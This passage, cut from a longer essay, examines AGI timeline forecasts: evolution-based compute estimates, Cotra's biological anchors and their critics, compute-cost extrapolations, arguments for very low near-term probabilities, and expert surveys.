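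The method also becomes less informative as models improve. A set of tasks can't measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks, and long tasks are expensive to add because METR first has to find skilled people to do them. Most of its tasks are self-contained and have results that a program can score, whereas employees often have to work out what the task is. So the method provides the least evidence about the kind of work that separates a very good tool from an AGI.

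EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work, but that the company reported no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported a gain of 6.2 points on an internal successor to GDPval, which outsiders can't easily check.

ASI-Bench tests AI systems on 60 research projects from 11 scientific fields, varying how much guidance they get. According to Unizen AI's summary, the best published score was 72.3 out of 100 when the instructions included the full method and 51.6 when they gave only the objective and the data. The average over 18 combinations of models and software fell by 24 points. Choosing the method is a large part of a researcher's job, so this drop gives some support to the view that an ingredient is missing, although it may shrink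 as models improve. ARC Prize plans to test for something similar in the fourth version of its benchmark, due in early 2027, which Faisal says will require new ideas rather than the application of known ones.

The top combination on ASI-Bench cost about $1,550 for a complete run, or $26 a project, so the price of an attempt is not the obstacle there. Unizen AI claims that its own software scored 79.9 for 20 cents of electricity and laptop wear. Unizen AI did the scoring itself, and the software uses a separate mathematical model built for each of the 60 projects. The 20 cents excludes the cost of building those models.

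## Forecasts that turn sufficiency into dates

Nobody has built an AGI, so forecasters who want a date have to estimate the resources it would take. Many of them start from evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence.

### What evolution proves

Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan, by selecting only for survival and reproduction. So trial and error is sufficient in principle for human-level intelligence, and premise 1 of the dynamite argument is true of at least one method. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers drew a stronger conclusion, that engineers will probably match evolution within this century. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine two arguments for it. The first is that a problem a blind process solved can't be extremely hard, so clever engineers will solve it too. The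 second is that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun evolution.

Whether evolution could be rerun on a computer depends on how much computing it would take. About 10^19 insects are alive. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, they have 10^24 neurons in total, and Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to include all other animals. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to simulate these 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than they work in nature. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this would require between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on the detail of the simulation. (Their own inputs suggest about 10^34 for the lower end.) The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16. They assumed a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, so a century of progress would make computers 10^15 times faster, just enough to reach the bottom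 of their range.

Engineers could improve on a faithful copy of evolution, because most of the evolutionary process was wasteful. Much of the selection was for things like resistance to parasites, mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and animals often lived in places so dangerous that a bigger brain wasn't worth having. But Shulman and Bostrom can't tell whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. Starting from 10^34 operations a second, a reduction of 5 leaves 10^29, far beyond any computer, while a reduction of 25 leaves 10^9, which a phone can manage. Evolution therefore establishes premise 1 but leaves premise 2 almost completely open.

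Both arguments also assume that evolution's success on Earth was not a fluke. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence were common. We could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here doesn't tell us how often it evolves. This is called an observer selection effect.

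How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in probability. In a thought experiment, a coin toss decides how many people exist. Heads creates ten, in rooms 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On one view, you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1 per cent after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. On the other view, your existence is also evidence for the larger group, because it had more places for you to fill. This cancels the first effect, so heads and tails are equally likely.

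If we assume that our existence is evidence that there are more observers, then it is also overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution produces many more observers. Shulman and Bostrom admit that drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable. Without that assumption, we need evidence that selection effects can't distort, and Shulman and Bostrom find two kinds.

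The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since evolved good memories and tool use on separate branches. We were bound to find such abilities in our own ancestors, however rarely they evolve, but we weren't bound to find them in octopuses. The evolution of a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system is therefore probably not a fluke. This evidence doesn't cover the step from a crow's abilities to a person's, which has happened only once.

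The other evidence is timing. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in a time t grows as t^n. So among planets where intelligence appears at all within the habitable period T, the share where it appears by time t is

(t/T)^n.

Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that the Earth has about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left. If evolving intelligence takes seven hard steps, then (4.4/5.5)^7, or 21 per cent, of the planets where it evolves would have it as early as ours did. With a hundred hard steps, the share would be about one in five billion. We therefore didn't pass through hundreds of hard steps. But this limits only the number of steps, and a single one could still have had odds of one in 10^1000. If that step came before the first nervous systems, its difficulty may matter little to engineers,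 because they don't have to reproduce the evolution of cells.

### Cotra's anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the best-known attempt to use biology to forecast a date. Ajeya Cotra wrote it while at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The concept overlaps with AGI but isn't the same. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, the framework treats compute as the main bottleneck, so the question becomes when the cost, C(t), will fall to the budget, B(t).

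Cotra's largest estimate is the evolution anchor. Neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. She assumes that 10^21 animals were alive at a typical moment, each with a nervous system like that of a nematode worm, which performs about 10^4 FLOP a second. That gives

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP.

Her smallest estimate is the lifetime anchor. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second and a person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive, a human education takes 10^24 FLOP. She multiplies this by about a thousand because machines learn less efficiently than children and lack what evolution built into children.

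Estimates for training a neural network somewhat larger than a brain fall between these. They depend on the "horizon", the length of time the network must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Simplifying her formula, suppose the network has 3 × 10^14 parameters, needs one piece of experience per parameter, and uses 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience. Training then takes 3 × 10^30 FLOP if each piece lasts one second, and about 10^38 if each lasts a year. The genome anchor also uses long horizons, but for a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

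| Anchor | Typical training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | about 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | between the short and long cases | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra says the weights are her own judgements, and they apply to the algorithms of 2020. In the last row, she gives a 10 per cent chance that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough. She could see a case for 25 per cent, but not for 50. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons, although its training used less computation than all the nervous systems on Earth perform in a second.

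Training runs have since tested the lower end. Outside estimates put the largest runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the computation in a human upbringing, and none produced AGI. Present methods therefore do not learn as efficiently as a child. Her adjusted figure of 10^27 is only twice as large as those runs, so training runs will soon test it too.

### Yudkowsky's objection

According to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, Cotra's report implied a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied that the approach could not produce a date. He argued that engineers will use a different method from evolution or the brain, so the amount of computing nature used doesn't tell us how much they will need. He also pointed to earlier estimates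 of this kind, such as Moravec's prediction that computers would match the brain by about 2010. In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky predicts that another biological estimate, published two years before the end of the world, will put AGI 30 years away.

A defender can reply that if evolution's method would work, 10^41 FLOP is at least an upper limit, and a method that needs less computation only brings the date forward. But that limit holds only if evolution on Earth was not a fluke, and it counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the world they lived in. Evolution already had a physically accurate environment, while engineers would have to simulate one or use robots. Shulman and Bostrom note that robots in the real world might need millions of years.

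The same review contains an analogy similar to the dynamite one. A program could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, so one can describe all progress in Go as making that search more efficient. Scott Alexander compares this to a Victorian scientist who says that people could always reach space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it, and that engineers only need to make ships more efficient. The description is true, but it doesn't help predict when rockets will arrive, because rockets aren't developed from ships.

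Yudkowsky seems to be right that we can learn little from the anchors about how much compute the method that eventually works will need. They are more useful against the claim that this amount must be out of reach, because anyone who makes that claim then has to say how the amount compares with 10^41 FLOP.

### Closing a gap of 200 trillion

The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times the largest runs of 2025. Training compute for the largest models has grown by a factor of about five a year. If it went on growing at that rate, the gap would close in

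ln(2 × 10^14) / ln 5 ≈ 20 years.

If better algorithms also cut the compute required by a factor of three each year, the combined factor is 15 a year, and the gap closes in about 12 years. On these assumptions, a compute requirement that looks impossible to meet would be met in the late 2030s, or in the mid-2040s without the algorithmic gains.

The cost these assumptions imply makes them harder to believe. If the cost of the largest runs keeps growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, from about $490 million in 2025, one run will cost nearly $20 trillion after twelve years, about a sixth of the world's current annual output. After twenty years it will cost more than 150 times that output, which nobody will pay.

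Suppose instead that spending stops growing when a single run costs $1.2 trillion, or 1 per cent of present world output, which would take about nine years. After that, compute grows only because its price halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed. Without better algorithms, the gap closes after 76 years rather than 20. If algorithms improve threefold each year, it closes after 15 years rather than 12. The spending limit therefore causes a much shorter delay if algorithms keep improving.

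That makes the algorithms the weakest part of the calculation. Researchers measured the threefold yearly improvement by the compute language models needed to reach fixed test scores, and it may not apply to anything like evolution. Over 12 years it would also compound to a factor of more than half a million, and a method that needs so much less compute than evolution did would hardly be the same method.

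People have also been bad at predicting budgets. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, answered questions about AI. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run up to 2025 was $35 million, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion. A later estimate was $490 million, fourteen times the superforecasters' median and about half of Cotra's figure. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's model and left her compute requirements unchanged. Changing these inputs, which one might have expected to be the easiest to forecast, moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090.

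Cotra's largest error was probably to underestimate algorithmic progress. She assumed that it would halve the compute required every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement by a factor of 16 in a decade. Epoch AI's later central estimate was a halving every eight months, which reduces it by a factor of about 33,000 over the same period. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits her with foreseeing the importance of scaling and the AI boom, but says that a date centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". That claim is too strong, because many experts still give dates close to the 2050s.

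### The case for less than one in a thousand

In late 2025 Bouchard, who used AlphaStar to argue that machines learn too slowly, put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well below one in 1,000, and perhaps below one in 10,000. Bouchard grants that AI will eventually reach AGI, but gives five reasons why scaling can't achieve it in seven years.

Bouchard's argument from physical limits relies on Ord's estimate that another round of scaling RL would take a million data centres. Nobody has built these, so the premise has held for one training recipe. But models improved greatly in 2026 without them, so the lack of them did not stop progress.

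Bouchard's next reason is that an AGI would have to see, and that AI can't learn from video the way language models learn from text. How much models learn from video is still unclear. In any case, an AGI probably wouldn't need sight if AGI means doing most intellectual work as well as people can, because blind people do such work.

The premise about missing data has held up better. As in 2025, almost no recordings of psychotherapy, private negotiations or workers using obscure machines exist for training. But this blocks AGI only if a system needs a large collection of examples for every skill, which is Bouchard's fourth premise. Opponents in StarCraft invent new strategies and most jobs change too, so a system that needs thousands of times more practice than a person can't keep up.

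This fourth premise has weakened the most. After GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, it is no longer generally true that AI systems need far more experience than people to learn something new. A defender of the premise can still doubt that they would keep up with a changing job.

FunSearch had already disproved Bouchard's last premise, that language models had never produced a correct new idea. Bouchard also expected the stock market value of AI companies to collapse, which would have cut the budgets for scaling, but it had not collapsed a year later.

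Even if all five premises were still reasonable, they would not justify the number. Suppose that each would be enough to prevent AGI by 2032, and that we are 75 per cent sure of each. If they were independent, the chance that all five are wrong would be 0.25^5, or about one in 1,000. But they are not independent, because a system that learned quickly from a few examples would need no library of therapy sessions, would adapt to new strategies, would get more from video, and might need much less electricity. If one discovery could overturn all five, the chance that they are all wrong could be as high as 25 per cent. Five fairly good reasons can therefore leave us far from nearly certain. The 25 per cent is not an estimate of the probability of AGI, which might not arrive even if all five premises were wrong.

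### How long a missing idea takes

Bouchard expects AGI to require some successor to language models, and thinks it very unlikely that such a successor could go from conception to AGI in seven years. A commenter replied that in 2018 the language-model approach amounted to a paper or two, and that anyone who had described the systems of 2025 then would have sounded absurd. Bouchard answered that after seven years those systems were still not AGI. Both are right, but one example of rapid progress can't establish how long the next step will take.

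Scott Alexander tries to put a number on it in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He accepts, for the sake of argument, that language models will never become AGI and that the field needs a new idea as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind them. To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the present is a random moment in the interval between two breakthroughs, and t years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next comes within x years is

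x / (x + t).

Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the median wait is nine years and the chance of a breakthrough within three years is 3/12, or 25 per cent. An advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has a 25 per cent chance of arriving within about five years. People who think language models will reach AGI by themselves often expect it in three to five years too, so needing a new idea might not delay AGI.

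By the same formula, the chance of another transformer-sized advance within six years is 40 per cent. For the chance to be as low as Bouchard's one in 1,000, the period would have to be about three days.

But the rule uses only the time since the last event, so the answer depends on which event one picks. AGI has not arrived in the 71 years since the Dartmouth proposal, and applying the formula to that period gives about an 8 per cent chance of AGI within six years and a median date of 2097. An advance as large as the transformer also might not be the one that AGI needs. If only one such advance in three were, the 25 per cent would fall to about 8 per cent.

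*New Paradigms Won't Save You* has a better argument about what happens after the discovery. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, and companies spent most of that time reaching the necessary scale. They now have the data centres, so they could apply a new method at full scale almost at once. Scott Alexander also claims that if scaling stalls, companies will try the proposals they already have, find one that works within months, and continue from where they stopped. This would follow if one of those proposals works, but his only reason to think one will is that earlier obstacles were overcome.

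If he is right about any of this, AGI could arrive soon even if present methods lack a necessary ingredient.

### Fusion or the Manhattan Project

In an online discussion of Ord's analysis of RL, one reader proposed that the length of the wait depends on whether the bottleneck is scientific or engineering. Fusion power has a scientific bottleneck, because nobody can change the physics that makes hot plasma unstable, and decades of funding have not removed it. The Manhattan Project had an engineering bottleneck. Physicists already understood fission, and the government funded several ways of making bomb material at once until some worked. The reader thought RL's inefficiency was also an engineering problem, because the basic design of the models exists and companies have a strong incentive to find a cheaper way to train them. Companies had already replaced one complicated method of training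 on human preferences with a simpler one.

Bouchard argued that labeling an idea science or engineering doesn't show whether it will take 2 years, 20 or 200. Finding a new planet around another star is science and fairly easy, while building a town on Mars is engineering and extremely hard. Bouchard also objected to reasoning that, when the causes of a trend are running out, new ones will appear because the trend ought to continue.

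The reader conceded that the analogy was loose, but added that companies keep their best RL methods secret. The reader also proposed a test. If systems trained with RL made no substantial gains in the next 18 to 24 months despite continued investment, the sceptics would be right. Large gains would suggest that the companies had found more efficient methods. A year later the gains are clearly large, though outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from RL.

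Fission and fusion were both sufficient in principle, and both had been shown to work. The atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. The first large hydrogen bomb exploded in 1952, but there is still no commercial fusion power station. The atomic bomb differed in that physicists could estimate R by 1940. They calculated that it would take kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tonnes. For AGI, the closest thing to such an estimate is Cotra's table, whose rows differ by 14 orders of magnitude.

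### What experts have been asked

Surveys of experts seem to offer a way round these difficulties, but the organisers have asked quite different questions.

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey result that sceptics quote most. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The question was about whether a method can work and included no date. Someone who expected a new method to produce AGI in 2028 could have answered "very unlikely", as could someone who thought AGI was centuries away. In a discussion of Bouchard's views, one commenter argued that "unlikely" can easily mean a chance above 10 per cent. Another replied that people mean very different things by the word. The survey also predates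 the models of 2026.

In October 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. AI Impacts also told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their answers therefore leave out delays from law, public resistance or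 war.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey set a high standard for AGI, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

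| Organiser | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | published March 2025 | Will scaling current approaches yield AGI? | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply? | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply? | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists? | 2050 (experts), if before 2100 |

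The institute's question is conditional on AGI arriving, which is easy to miss. An 80 per cent chance of AGI this century, combined with an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional median is later than 2050.

A forecast can have a late median and still give a substantial chance of an early date. The medians beyond 2045 that Bouchard cites therefore do not show that a forecast of almost no chance by 2032 is in line with others. Cotra's report had a median of 2052 but gave a 10 per cent chance by 2031, more than a hundred times Bouchard's figure.

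The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolates from measurements instead of polling. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would reach a working month in a little over a year and a working year of 2,000 hours in about two and a half years. A forecaster can therefore get from present systems to dates before 2030 without estimating the cost of AGI.

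Such an extrapolation assumes that developers go as fast as technically possible, with no pause for safety and no shortage of money or chips. It also assumes that a model with a 50 per cent chance of completing a year-long software project would be close to AGI. If its chance of failing were the same in each hour of work, that model would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 29 hours.
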